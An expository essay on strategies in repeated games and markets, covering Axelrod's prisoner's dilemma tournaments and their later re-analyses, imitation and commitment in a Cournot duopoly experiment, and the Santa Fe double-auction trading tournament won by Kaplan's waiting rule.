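Leslie Downing and another entrant, Stanley Quayle, each submitted the revised program to the second tournament, and eleven-year-old Steve Newman submitted a slightly different one. All three entries finished in the bottom half. One reason was TESTER, a program that defected in the first round to test its opponent's response. If its opponent ever defected, TESTER responded by cooperating and then played tit for tat. Otherwise it cooperated in rounds 2 and 3 and then defected every other round.

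TESTER cooperated slightly more than half the time after the revised programs cooperated. With p just above 0.5 and q still at its starting value of 0, the programs estimated that cooperating was worth a little over 1.5 points a round and defecting only 1. They therefore kept cooperating and earned about half of what two cooperating players would. If they had defected in round 2, TESTER would have cooperated and then played tit for tat, but they never defected and so never observed this response.

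The pessimistic version provoked the defections that it then measured, and the hopeful version never tried the move that would have corrected its estimate. In a repeated game, a player sees only how her opponent responds to the moves she makes, and testing him can change how he behaves afterwards.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980 code to run again and tested the entries in new conditions. Some tests added noise, a small probability that a program's move is the opposite of the one it chose. Others added 209 more strategies, mostly from later research. The table shows where four of the original entries ranked.

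| | Original tournament, 63 programs | Same programs, 1% noise | 272 programs, no noise | 272 programs, 1% noise | 272 programs, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 | 28 | 57 | 70 | 69 |
| Downing's revised program | 40 | 7 | 32 | 23 | 11 |
| Quayle's version | 38 | 6 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Newman's version | 42 | 10 | 36 | 27 | 15 |

All three forecasters beat tit for tat in each of the four new conditions. Knight and colleagues suggest that some of the more sophisticated programs were too elaborate for the cooperative field of 1980, and that their extra mechanisms became useful against more varied opponents or when there were errors. Noise may help the DOWNING programs in particular, because it makes them occasionally defect by accident, which gives them data on how the opponent responds to a defection. Against TESTER, they would never have gotten this data without an accident.

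Noise badly hurts tit for tat. If two tit for tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident can leave both defecting. With any small error rate, over a long enough match, they spend about a quarter of the time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25 points, the same as two players who choose at random.

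### How much the result depended on the design

The tournaments are usually taken to show that a player should be nice, retaliate at once, forgive quickly and not try to be clever. Rapoport and colleagues argue that tit for tat's success depended on the format, the scoring and the payoffs. To test the effect of the format, they divided the 15 programs of the first tournament into three groups of five and put the winner of each group into a final. They did this for all 756,756 possible divisions, using the original scores. Tit for tat won 11% of these tournaments, compared with 30% for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and 25% for the program that originally finished sixth.

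The margins in those finals were tiny. Tit for tat scored 595 against each of these two programs, and they scored 600 against it. These scores result if both sides cooperate for 198 rounds and the other program defects in the last two. The two programs used the backward reasoning of equilibrium theory only at the end of the match. In a final between nice programs, those few points were enough to win. Nice programs won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments, so the change of format affects which nice program wins but doesn't weaken the case for being nice.

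Counting wins instead of points makes a much larger difference. Tit for tat can never win a match, so it comes last. But this criterion rewards a program for doing better than its opponent even when both do badly. JOSS, which played tit for tat with occasional unprovoked defections, beat tit for tat by 230 points to 225, when both could have had 600. If the aim is to earn as much as possible, points are the better measure. Rapoport and colleagues note, however, that most entrants seem to have designed their programs to win individual matches, although the stated goal was to maximise points. That would have made it easier for a program designed to maximise points to do well.

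They suspect that tit for tat would lose if the loss from being exploited were far larger than the possible gain from mutual cooperation. They did not run a tournament with such payoffs, but they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

Chance and small details of the code also mattered. The programs from the first tournament have been lost. In a reconstruction from Axelrod's written descriptions, reported on the blog Un peu de math, an entry by Bernard Grofman won and tit for tat came eighth. For the second tournament, Knight and colleagues had the original programs, some of which choose partly at random. They ran the tournament 25,000 times, and tit for tat won 63% of the time. Most of the other wins went to an entry by Otto Borufsen, which plays much like tit for tat but has ways to escape cycles of retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks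 how often the opponent has cooperated, and switches to defecting if the opponent looks random or very uncooperative.

Tit for tat still usually won when only a few new strategies joined the field. Knight and colleagues tried every way of adding one to four of the 209 later strategies, and tit for tat won between 61% and 85% of the resulting tournaments, depending on the number added. They describe the original field as especially favourable to tit for tat. Programs cooperated 75% of the time on average, partly because many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with rules like tit for tat.

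### What wins against a wider range of opponents

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran about 45,600 tournaments so that their results would not depend on any one field of entrants. For each tournament, they drew strategies at random from a collection of 195 and varied the length of the matches. A quarter of the tournaments had matches of fixed length and no noise, and the rest had noise, a random ending or both.

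Tit for tat was not among the top 15 strategies in any of the four types. In an earlier version of the study with the same title, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) report that tit for tat's median position in fixed-length tournaments without noise was about a third of the way down the field. No single strategy did well in every type of tournament, but the winners tended to share certain traits:

- They were nice when there was no noise or the matches were long.
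- They retaliated readily in short matches and were more generous when there was noise.
- They were a little envious, in that they sometimes took advantage of an opponent.
- They were often complex, which contradicts Axelrod's advice not to be too clever.
- They adapted to the field. In most types of tournament, the winner cooperated about as often as the average program.

Tit for tat may have succeeded early on because it copies its opponents and so cooperates about as often as they do. Strategies that try to extort a larger share from every opponent did poorly, and Glynatsi and colleagues think this is because they can't return to mutual cooperation when they meet a strong opponent.

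Machine learning produced 10 of the top 15 strategies in fixed-length tournaments without noise. Harper, Knight and colleagues had introduced these strategies in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) and tested them in a tournament of 176 strategies. They ran that tournament 50,000 times, and tit for tat never won. Some of the trained strategies are lookup tables that give a move for each recent pattern of play, and others are small neural networks. The training program tried many variants against a large set of opponents and kept those that scored best.

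These strategies benefit from a forecast of a population. Training finds a good response to the kinds of opponent in the collection, so, unlike DOWNING, the strategy doesn't start each match from nothing. Training also gives these strategies an advantage in these comparisons, because many of their opponents were in the training set. Glynatsi and colleagues found that some strategies trained in narrow conditions had overfitted, while those trained with noise coped better with new conditions.

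### Forecasters that protect cooperation while they learn

Later programs show that modelling an individual opponent can also work well. One is DBS, which Au and Nau described in *Maintaining cooperation in noisy environments* (2006). DBS looks for fixed patterns in the opponent's play, such as always cooperating after mutual cooperation. When the opponent breaks a pattern, DBS waits a few moves to see whether the change persists before revising its model. This often lets it distinguish an accident from a real change of behaviour, whereas tit for tat punishes both. DBS then searches ahead through possible sequences of moves to find the best one, according to the documentation of Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies.

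In the noisy category of a 2005 competition with 165 entries, the best version of DBS came third. The two programs ahead of it belonged to teams whose other programs sacrificed their own scores to help them. DBS did even better in the study by Glynatsi and colleagues, where it won at least half of the tournaments it entered with noise of up to 10%. Au and Nau explain that the method works because many programs follow clear deterministic patterns. A more erratic opponent would be harder for DBS to model.

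Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoids DOWNING's problem with a program that starts by playing a forgiving form of tit for tat. It overlooks unprovoked defections unless they are clearly more frequent than the noise would explain. Meanwhile, it estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, and it switches to the best response to that model only afterwards. Against the 239 strategies in the Axelrod-Python library, it outperformed earlier tournament champions at noise levels from 0 to 10%.

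But Hutter points out that tournaments don't properly test whether a strategy cooperates with a copy of itself when there is a lot of noise, or whether cooperating is the best way to play against it, though both matter elsewhere. His first program could guarantee neither property, but a second version could guarantee both by going back to forgiving tit for tat under certain conditions, and its tournament results were only modestly worse. A player who expects to meet others using the same program, or opponents who will work out how she plays, has good reason to accept slightly lower tournament results.

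Language models reason about their opponents in words, but this has not reliably led to good results. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments between classic strategies such as tit for tat and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that have since been replaced by newer ones. Nearly 32,000 written explanations show the models considering the opponent's likely strategy. This reasoning affected their choices, but the models still played very differently. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to restore cooperation. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even among hostile opponents, with disastrous results.

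## Copying a rival firm, and the advantage of not responding

Tit for tat copies the opponent's last move whether or not that move was profitable. A business owner might find it more natural to copy a competitor only when the competitor has earned more. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) had people compete against this imitation rule and four others in a simulated market. On average, people earned less than the imitation rule but more than the other four, two of which best-respond to a forecast.

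### Two firms in one market

Two firms make the same product, and each decides how much to produce without seeing the other's decision. The price is 109 minus their total output, but never less than 0, and each unit costs 1 to make. As long as total output is below 109, a firm's profit is

profit = (108 − total output) × own output

Economists call this a Cournot duopoly, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed such markets in 1838. If one firm produces y, the other's best response is (108 − y)/2. Each firm's output is the best response to the other's only if both produce 36.

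| | Firm A's output | Firm B's output | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 36 | 36 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Highest joint profit, split equally | 27 | 27 | 1,458 | 1,458 |
| A always produces 54, B best-responds | 54 | 27 | 1,458 | 729 |
| Price equal to cost | 54 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Both firms would earn more if each produced 27 rather than 36. But each would then be tempted to expand, because a firm that produces 40 while the other stays at 27 earns 1,640.

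Firm A always produces 54 and earns 162 more than it would in equilibrium. In any single round, it could earn even more by cutting its output to 40 or 41, the best response to B's output of 27. But B would then expect a lower output from A and produce more. Economists call A the Stackelberg leader and B the follower.

Both firms make the same profit on each unit, so whenever the price is above cost, the firm that produces more earns more. Copying the more successful firm therefore means copying the larger output, which lowers the price for both.

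### People against five computer rules

The experiment had 681 participants. Most played over the internet for a place on a high-score table, and 50 played in a laboratory for money. Each person played 40 rounds against one of five programs, without knowing its rule:

- Best response expects the person to repeat their last output and best-responds to that.
- Fictitious play best-responds to the frequencies of all the person's past outputs.
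- Imitation copies the person's last output if it earned more than the program's own, and otherwise repeats its own.
- Reinforcement learning chooses at random, but favours outputs close to those that have earned it the most so far.
- Trial and error changes its output by 4 units each round. It keeps going in the same direction if its profit rose and turns back if its profit fell.

The researchers added small random variations to make the rules harder to guess.

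Duersch (also spelled Dürsch), Oechssler and Schipper (2008), in *Incentives for Subjects in Internet Experiments*, estimated how much the choice of program affected the total profits of 705 first-time players, most of them from the same experiment. The table gives these effects relative to reinforcement learning. The profits per round are rough estimates based on these effects and the overall average, assuming that each program faced about the same number of people. The outputs are averages for all internet matches, including repeat matches.

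| Program | Effect on people's total profit | People's profit per round | People's output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | +10,261 | 1,270 | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| Fictitious play | +8,960 | 1,240 | 46.1 | 31.9 |
| Trial and error | +3,558 | 1,100 | 49.0 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 1,010 | 47.5 | 35.7 |
| Imitation | −22,280 | 460 | 46.4 | 48.4 |

First-time players earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit of 1,296 even against the two forecasting programs, but those programs earned less still. Players who came back for another match had a median profit above 1,296 against best response, fictitious play and reinforcement learning.

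Against four of the programs, people produced far more than the output that would have maximized their profit in a single round. The best-response program, for instance, produced 27.8 on average, against which the most profitable output was 40. People averaged 52, which reduced their profit in the current round but kept the program's output low in the next. Dürsch and colleagues call this strategic teaching. One participant produced 55 in all 40 rounds.

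Another participant found a way to earn even more from the best-response program, by repeating the outputs 108, 70, 54 and 42 with slight variations. Leaving out the random variation, the cycle works like this:

| Person's output | What the program expects | Program's output | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 42 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 108 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 70 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 54 | 27 | 1,638 |

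The first step of the cycle floods the market and drives the program out for a round. The participant's cycle earns an average of 1,520 per round, compared with 1,458 for a firm that always produces 54. The best possible cycle earns 1,522. The participant commented "tried to trick him" after one match and "tricked him" after another.

The researchers also simulated a player with a perfect forecast of the program's next output, including its random variation. This simulated player chose the most profitable response each round, ignoring the effect on later rounds. Returning players earned more on average than it did against the programs that used best response, reinforcement learning and trial and error. Against these programs, they therefore gained more from influencing later moves than they would have from perfectly predicting the next one.

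Luck also played a part. Nine of the ten highest scorers faced a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which sometimes got stuck at a very low output and left most of the market to the person.

People who played for money in the laboratory produced less than those on the internet, but they too earned more than every program except imitation. People might have been less aggressive against human opponents. In a similar experiment between people, average output was 9% below the equilibrium level, whereas people facing the programs produced about a third more than that level on the internet and 17% more in the laboratory. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may expect a human rival to retaliate or to be harder to fool.

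### Why imitation is hard to beat

As long as the price is above cost, the imitation program never lowers its output, because the firm with the larger output always earns more. Dürsch (2010), in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, calculates an opponent's best strategy against the program, leaving out the random variation. Suppose the program starts at 40. If the opponent produces more, the program will copy her and stay at the higher level. Her most profitable plan is to produce 34 every round, which earns her 46,240 over 40 rounds, while the program earns about 54,400. In equilibrium, each firm would earn 51,840.

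If she only wants to finish ahead of the program, she can switch to 54 in the first round and lead by 196 points. The program then copies her, and she can never extend her lead. A firm that always produces 54 against a best responder finishes 29,160 points ahead.

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, prove a general result for games in which two players have the same finite set of actions and the same payoffs. The imitator copies his opponent's last action if it earned strictly more than his own, and otherwise repeats his own. Even an opponent who knows this rule and never makes a mistake can increase her lead without limit only if the game contains a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, where each action earns less than the next when they are played against each other.

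Each time she wins a round, he switches to the action that beat him, so to win again she needs an action that beats that one. There are only finitely many actions, so if she keeps winning, she must eventually repeat one, which completes a circle of actions where each beats the one before. In rock-paper-scissors, she can beat an imitator in every round by playing paper against his rock, scissors against his paper, and so on. If the game has no such circle, he eventually reaches an action she can't beat, such as 54 in the duopoly.

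Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Once Beaten, Never Again*, prove a stronger result for exact potential games. In these games, a single function gives the change in a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. When the two players have the same actions and payoffs, this is equivalent to giving each action x a score f(x), so that a player's lead in any round is the difference between the two scores. The duopoly has this property while the price is above 0. If she produces x and he produces y, her lead is

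(108 − x − y)(x − y) = x(108 − x) − y(108 − y)

so the score is f(x) = x(108 − x), which is highest at 54.

After each round, the imitator either copies her action or keeps his own because its score is at least as high. His score in the next round is therefore at least as high as hers in this one. When the leads from all the rounds are added up, each of her scores except the last is cancelled by his next one, which leaves

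total lead ≤ f(her last action) − f(his first action)

Her total lead can never exceed the largest lead that is possible in a single round, however long they play.

The same argument works for tit for tat, which always copies. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, also prove the converse for symmetric games, where both players have the same actions and payoffs. If such a game isn't an exact potential game, some opponent can build up an unlimited lead over tit for tat. Every symmetric game with only two actions is an exact potential game, which is why tit for tat could never finish more than 5 points behind an opponent in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments.

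In the duopoly experiment, the price couldn't fall below 0, which is enough to make tit for tat exploitable. Suppose an opponent repeats the outputs 54, 108 and 0. When she produces 54, tit for tat copies her previous 0, so she has the market to herself and earns 2,916. She then produces 108 while tit for tat produces 54. The price falls to 0, and she loses 108 while tit for tat loses 54. Finally, she produces nothing while tit for tat copies her 108, and both earn 0. Her lead grows by 2,862 every three rounds. The imitation program would copy her output of 54 the first time and keep producing 54 from then on.

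An imitator can be exploited if he copies his rival when their profits are tied. Suppose two shops sell identical goods, and the imitator's price is equal to cost. If his rival charges more, neither makes any profit. If he then raised his price to match hers, she could undercut him repeatedly until the price was back at cost, and start again. The proofs also require that he can see what she earns, and they cover only two players.

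### Beating a rival and earning a profit

These theorems limit how far an imitator can fall behind, but they don't guarantee it a profit. In the duopoly experiment, people who played against the imitation program earned only about a third of the equilibrium profit. Whenever they tried a higher output, the program tended to copy it and keep producing that much, so profits fell over the match. Dürsch and colleagues report that both sides ended up with very low profits or losses.

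Two imitators can do even worse. The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1997 that if every firm in such a market copies the most successful one and occasionally makes a mistake, the price ends up close to cost almost all the time. Neither imitator beats the other, but both earn practically nothing, while two best responders settle at 36 and earn 1,296 each.

The opponent who exploits tit for tat with the cycle of 54, 108 and 0 gets further and further ahead, but she earns an average of only 936 per round. If she produced 27 every time, tit for tat would do the same, and both would earn 1,458 per round.

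Duersch and colleagues argue that there is no evolutionary pressure against imitation because it comes so close to the best-performing rules. This is convincing if a firm's survival depends on keeping up with its direct rival, but much less so if firms in many separate markets compete for the same investors, since two imitators that earn nothing would lose out to two best responders in another market. Tit for tat spread in Axelrod's simulation because its total score was high, although it never outscored an opponent in a match.

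### From imitation to collusion

Most earlier experiments on imitation in such markets lasted 40 to 60 rounds. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2012), 72 students played 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, in markets with two or three firms. They could see everyone's output and profit, but didn't know how profits depended on outputs. They got new rivals after every 400 rounds.

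The market had a different price formula from the duopoly above, so the last three rows of the table give its benchmarks. The other figures are medians.

| | Two firms: output | Two firms: profit | Three firms: output | Three firms: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 23.7 | 3.46 | 16.5 |
| Rounds 1–400 | 3.17 | 35.5 | 3.11 | 18.7 |
| Rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 63.1 | 2.74 | 21.2 |
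| Rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 68.5 | 2.08 | 26.7 |
| Price equal to cost | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 40 | 2.67 | 23.3 |
| Highest joint profit | 0.1 | 69 | 0.1 | 49 |

In the first 50 rounds, players competed away much of their profit, as they had in the earlier experiments. Then they began to produce less. In the two-firm markets, output fell below the equilibrium level and ended close to full collusion, which raised the firms' profits but would have hurt their customers. Output also fell in the three-firm markets, but they stayed well short of full collusion.

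Friedman and colleagues estimated that in the first 50 rounds of the two-firm markets, players closed about 60% of the gap in output when their rival had produced more, but hardly reacted when their rival had produced less. In the last 50 rounds, they closed 42% of the gap when the rival had produced more and 32% when the rival had produced less. The players had changed from copying the more profitable firm to matching their rival in both directions, much as tit for tat does. They also tended to continue changes in output that had raised their profit and reverse those that had lowered it.

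Matching makes collusion possible because a rival soon follows any cut in output, which raises both firms' profits, and soon follows any increase, so the firm that increased its output doesn't keep its gain for long. The same difference between the two rules appears in the duopoly with the computer programs. If imitation starts at an output of 40, an opponent can earn at most 46,240 over 40 rounds. If tit for tat starts at 40, the opponent can produce 27 for 39 rounds and 40 in the last, and both earn 58,151.

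The players managed this without good forecasts or equilibrium reasoning. Most knew that a firm could gain by breaking away from full collusion, and collusion broke down near the end of each block of 400 rounds. But very few realised that the best response to the equilibrium output was that same output. Even after 1,200 rounds, the players' choices did not tend towards best responses.

### The advantage of not responding

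A firm that always produces 54 makes no forecasts, yet it does very well against a rival that forecasts correctly. The rival earns 729 by producing 27, but would earn only 648 by producing the equilibrium amount and nothing by matching the firm's 54. The better the rival is at predicting the firm's output and responding to it, the more reliably the firm earns 1,458.

Game theorists call this commitment. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet described an extreme form of it, "the tyranny of the weak", in repeated games between a player who can use only simple, machine-like rules and an opponent with no such limits. The opponent does best to find out which rule she faces and respond to it, so the limited player can gain by picking a rule whose best response suits him. He can't do this in a zero-sum game, because any gain for her is a loss for him.

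Commitment works only if the other player knows about it or has time to learn. Suppose both firms have been producing 36 and one switches to 54. In the first round it earns 972, which is 324 less than before. A best responder then cuts its output to 27, and the committed firm earns 162 more than before in every later round, so it has made up its loss after three rounds. A forecaster who learns more slowly is harder to exploit. If the other firm uses fictitious play and has already seen 20 rounds of 36, the committed firm needs 117 rounds to make up its losses.

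The imitation program can also benefit from commitment, since it does not lower its output. An opponent who understood this would cut their own output, and the program would earn more than in equilibrium. But people in the experiment didn't know the program's rule, and many raised their output instead, which reduced profits for both sides.

Two stubborn firms also hurt each other, since both earn nothing if they produce 54. Suppose that a share p of firms always produce 54, and the rest foresee what their rival will do and best-respond. The average profits are

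stubborn firm: 1,458(1 − p)

forecaster: 1,296(1 − p) + 729p

Stubborn firms earn more than the others only if p is below 2/11, or about 18%. When p equals 2/11, both kinds of firm earn about 1,193, less than the 1,296 each would earn if none were stubborn.

A player also has a reason to commit in many other games when the opponent learns. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) shows that if an opponent uses a learning rule that leads to equilibrium in every finite game, a player can gain by teaching that opponent, securing at least the leader's payoff.

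### Rules that cover many situations

People often commit themselves by following a general rule instead of judging each case. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2015) gives the example of a shop that refuses a late return because "it is against our policy", even when the customer has an exceptional reason. The shop might do better to accept that one return. But if customers know that it never makes exceptions, they have no reason to invent excuses.

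Their model has two stages. First, each player decides which games to treat as the same. The players see each other's decisions, and then they play a game chosen at random. In one example, the game is equally likely to be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and the payoffs are nearly the same:

| | Both cooperate | Both defect | One defects: the defector gets | One defects: the cooperator gets |
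|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9 each | 1 each | 9.5 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 9 each | 1 each | 8.5 | 0 |

Players who tell the games apart defect in the prisoner's dilemma and get 1 each, so they average only 5 across the two games even if they always cooperate in the stag hunt. Players who treat both games as the same can cooperate in both and average 9. This is an equilibrium if each player defects in both games against a rival who tells them apart, which leaves that rival with 1.

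If a player could secretly tell the games apart, he would defect only in the prisoner's dilemma and average 9.25. Both players have this incentive, so neither would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Heller and Winter note that if players can't observe each other's rules at all, the only equilibria are those in which everyone judges each game separately.

They also find that if neither player can gain in any game by visibly moving first, judging each game separately is always an equilibrium. The duopoly doesn't meet this condition, because a leader earns 1,458 instead of 1,296, but zero-sum games do. In zero-sum games, treating different situations alike can't raise a player's average payoff in equilibrium, and equilibria that rely on it no longer hold if there is even a small chance the opponent doesn't see the rule.

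## The Santa Fe trading tournament

The imitator in the duopoly changed its output only when its competitor had earned more, so it relied on the competitor to try out new outputs. A program that won a trading tournament in the early 1990s similarly relied on other traders, letting them bargain until the price was nearly settled and then taking the deal.

### How a double auction works

In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post offers at the same time, and a trade takes place when someone accepts a price from the other side. Stock and commodity exchanges use versions of it. Suppose three buyers and three sellers can each trade one unit of the same good:

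| | Buyer's value | Seller's cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 260 | 100 |
| Second | 220 | 170 |
| Third | 160 | 240 |

A buyer's profit is her value minus the price, and a seller's profit is the price minus his cost. At a price of 200, two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell. Economists call this balance of supply and demand a competitive equilibrium, and any price between 170 and 220 produces it. The two trades create a total gain of 210, the most possible in this market.

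A competitive equilibrium specifies the price but not how traders should bargain. Working that out requires a Nash equilibrium of bidding strategies. Rust (1997), in *Dealing with the Complexity of Economic Calculations*, explains that the game-theoretic models of the double auction have no exact solutions and that even approximate ones appear intractable. Traders don't know each other's values and costs, so every bid or offer should change what they believe about everyone else, and a strategy has to specify what to do after every possible sequence of bids and offers. If six traders can each name one of 100 prices or stay silent, the first step alone has 101⁶ possible outcomes, more than a trillion. Yet in experiments, untrained students quickly learn to trade in these markets, and prices end up close to the competitive equilibrium.

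### The tournament and its winner

The Santa Fe Institute's *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), a guide sent to prospective entrants, names Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma contest as part of the tournament's inspiration. Trading alternated between two kinds of step. In the first, buyers could raise the best bid and sellers could undercut the lowest offer. In the second, only the buyer with the best bid could accept the lowest offer, and only the seller with the lowest offer could accept the best bid. Everyone saw all the bids, offers and trades, but not the others' values and costs. The organisers divided $10,000 among the entrants in proportion to their trading profits, so entrants had no reason to sacrifice profit to finish ahead of a rival.

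In *Characterizing effective trading strategies*, Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994) analysed the 30 programs that competed in the tournament in 1990 and 1991. The entrants included researchers from several fields and people from industry. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), most of their programs used simple rules of thumb. Others predicted future prices statistically, calculated an optimal bid or learned from experience.

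The winner was a simple rule by Todd Kaplan. Under the Santa Fe rules, a buyer could apply it as follows:

1. Post nothing while the best bid and the lowest offer are far apart.
2. When they are close and the offer would leave a profit, post a bid that matches the offer. This normally makes her the highest bidder.
3. Accept the offer in the next step.
4. If the market is about to close, jump in even though the gap is still wide. (*BSE* (2018), a guide to a simulated stock exchange that includes a version of the rule, describes this exception.)

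Suppose the sellers lower their best offer from 250 to 225 and then 200, while the buyers raise their best bid from 80 to 125 and then 180. A buyer with a value of 260 who takes the first profitable offer pays 250 and earns 10. If she uses Kaplan's rule, she waits until the gap between the best bid and the best offer has shrunk to 20, pays 200 and earns 60. By waiting, she risks losing the offer to another buyer.

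In their guide, written before the tournament, the organisers mentioned a similar strategy of letting other traders take the lead until a trade seemed imminent, but warned that it required good knowledge of how the others would probably behave. Kaplan's program used the gap between the current bid and ask to decide when to step in.

### Why waiting beat forecasting

Rust and colleagues report that the rule significantly outperformed more complex programs of all three kinds. Its win is not strong evidence that simplicity helps, since most of the entries were simple. Chen and Tai, in *A Comparison of Effective Trading Agents in Double Auction Markets*, point out that the winner did not predict, adapt or optimise, but that other programs that did none of these things could do badly. There is better evidence that waiting helps, because the second-place program used almost the same rule.

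In this market, values and costs stay the same for only a few trading periods. Rust argues that the noise and the small amount of data in a session make it very hard to identify any one opponent's strategy. He adds that a trader hardly needs to, since prices settle quickly and recent prices are then a good guide to what the others will accept.

Waiting also makes a forecast less valuable. A trader using Kaplan's rule waits while others narrow the gap between the best bid and the lowest offer. When the bid is 80 and the offer is 250, a good forecast could be worth much more to a buyer than it would be later, but it is also much harder to make. Once the bid is 180 and the offer is 200, even a buyer who knew exactly how the bargaining would end could hardly save more than 20 on that trade by holding out.

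A silent buyer also avoids bidding up the price and reveals less information. The Santa Fe guide advises entrants to watch where other traders stop bidding, since this can show how much they are able to pay. Opponents can't learn this from a buyer who bids only once, at a price a seller has already offered.

### When most traders wait

Rust and colleagues also ran simulations in which the more profitable programs became more common. Traders who made poor decisions soon died out, and Kaplan's rule did well while the different types were about equally common. But once most traders used it, the market became inefficient, meaning that traders missed many possible gains from trade. The rule's success then rose and fell in cycles.

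If every trader waits for others to narrow the gap between bids and offers, nobody trades until the market is about to close. The Santa Fe rules allowed only one trade per step, so traders who all wait for the last five steps can complete at most five trades, even if four buyers want four units each.

Like the stubborn firms in the duopoly, traders who wait do well only while there are few of them. Suppose a buyer and a seller can gain 160 between them. If both negotiate, they get 80 each. If only one waits, that trader gets 100 and the other gets 60. If both wait, they usually run out of time and get 20 each on average. With these profits, waiting earns more than negotiating only when fewer than a third of traders wait.

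HARRINGTON died out in Axelrod's simulation after the weak programs it exploited had disappeared. Kaplan's rule also needs other traders, but they only have to post prices and don't have to be weak. Their bargaining produces the narrow bid-ask gap that the rule uses as its signal, and the rule contributes nothing until it trades. *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (2011) therefore calls it a parasite strategy and compares it to livingagents, a program in the 2001 Trading Agent Competition that also relied on others to find a stable price.

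A rule that isn't parasitic can also lose its advantage when many traders use it. In *Use of Markov Chains to Design an Agent Bidding Strategy* (2011), once several sellers used a rule called CP, they competed with one another and could not out-earn a seller who modelled the auction mathematically.

### Efficient markets with unskilled traders

In 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people in a double auction with programs that named prices at random. One version had no limits. The other had a budget constraint, so that a buyer never bid above her value and a seller never asked for less than his cost. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* reprints the average efficiency of five markets with different supply and demand, where 100% means that traders achieved the highest possible total gain:

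| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no limits | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 48.8% | 86.0% |
| Random, with budget constraint | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| People | 99.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 90.2% |

The constraint works because it keeps most of the wrong people from trading. In the market with three buyers and three sellers, the third seller can't accept less than 240, and only the first buyer can pay that much. If that buyer picks a whole number from 1 to 260 at random, she bids 240 or more only 8% of the time. Buyers with high values also tend to bid more than buyers with low values, so they tend to trade earlier.

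Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten agreed that the market's rules matter a great deal, but argued that random traders are not enough to bring prices to the competitive equilibrium. They found that average prices came close to the equilibrium only when the supply and demand curves were about equally steep.

Efficiency measures the traders' total gain, not how they share it, so it is a poor guide to an individual trader's profit. If the first buyer trades with the first seller, their combined gain is 160 at any price. The buyer earns 150 of this at a price of 110, but only 10 at a price of 250. Rust notes that many of the tournament programs could easily exploit random traders. A trader who concludes from Gode and Sunder's results that skill doesn't matter could therefore lose most of her profit to the others, even in a market that is 99% efficient.

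Skilled traders can make a market less efficient. Suppose the third seller, whose cost is 240, persuades the careless first buyer to pay 250. If the second buyer then buys from the second seller and the third buyer from the first seller, there are three trades instead of two, but the total gain falls from 210 to 130. The third seller makes a profit of 10 that he would not have made at the competitive price.

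Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) found that prices in the tournament typically converged to the competitive equilibrium and that outcomes were nearly 100% efficient. Efficiency was about 97% when they excluded the programs that finished last, and somewhat lower when they included them.

Wright and Wellman (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, examined a more careful use of random traders, in which researchers first choose settings for the traders that are in equilibrium with one another. This requirement is much stronger than a budget constraint because the settings take the other traders into account. The study's findings generally support using such traders to study markets.

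### Later trading programs

Programs that came after the tournament did better than Kaplan's. One of them, GD, is a forecaster that the economists Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut published in 1998. It uses recent bids, offers and trades to estimate how likely the other side is to accept each price, and chooses the price with the highest expected profit. For example, a buyer with a value of 260 might estimate:

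| Bid | Chance of acceptance | Profit if accepted | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 50% | 70 | 35 |
| 200 | 70% | 60 | 42 |
| 220 | 95% | 40 | 38 |

She would bid 200. GD pools everyone's behaviour into a single estimate instead of modelling individual opponents, so it has far more observations than a model of one trader would.

Cliff and Bruten's ZIP is an adaptive rule. A ZIP seller raises its target profit after a competitor sells at a higher price than its own, and lowers it after buyers refuse a competitor's cheaper offer. In tests by Gerald Tesauro and Rajarshi Das in 2001, GD and ZIP each outperformed Kaplan's rule, both when a single trader of one type faced a market of the other and when the market was split evenly between the two types.

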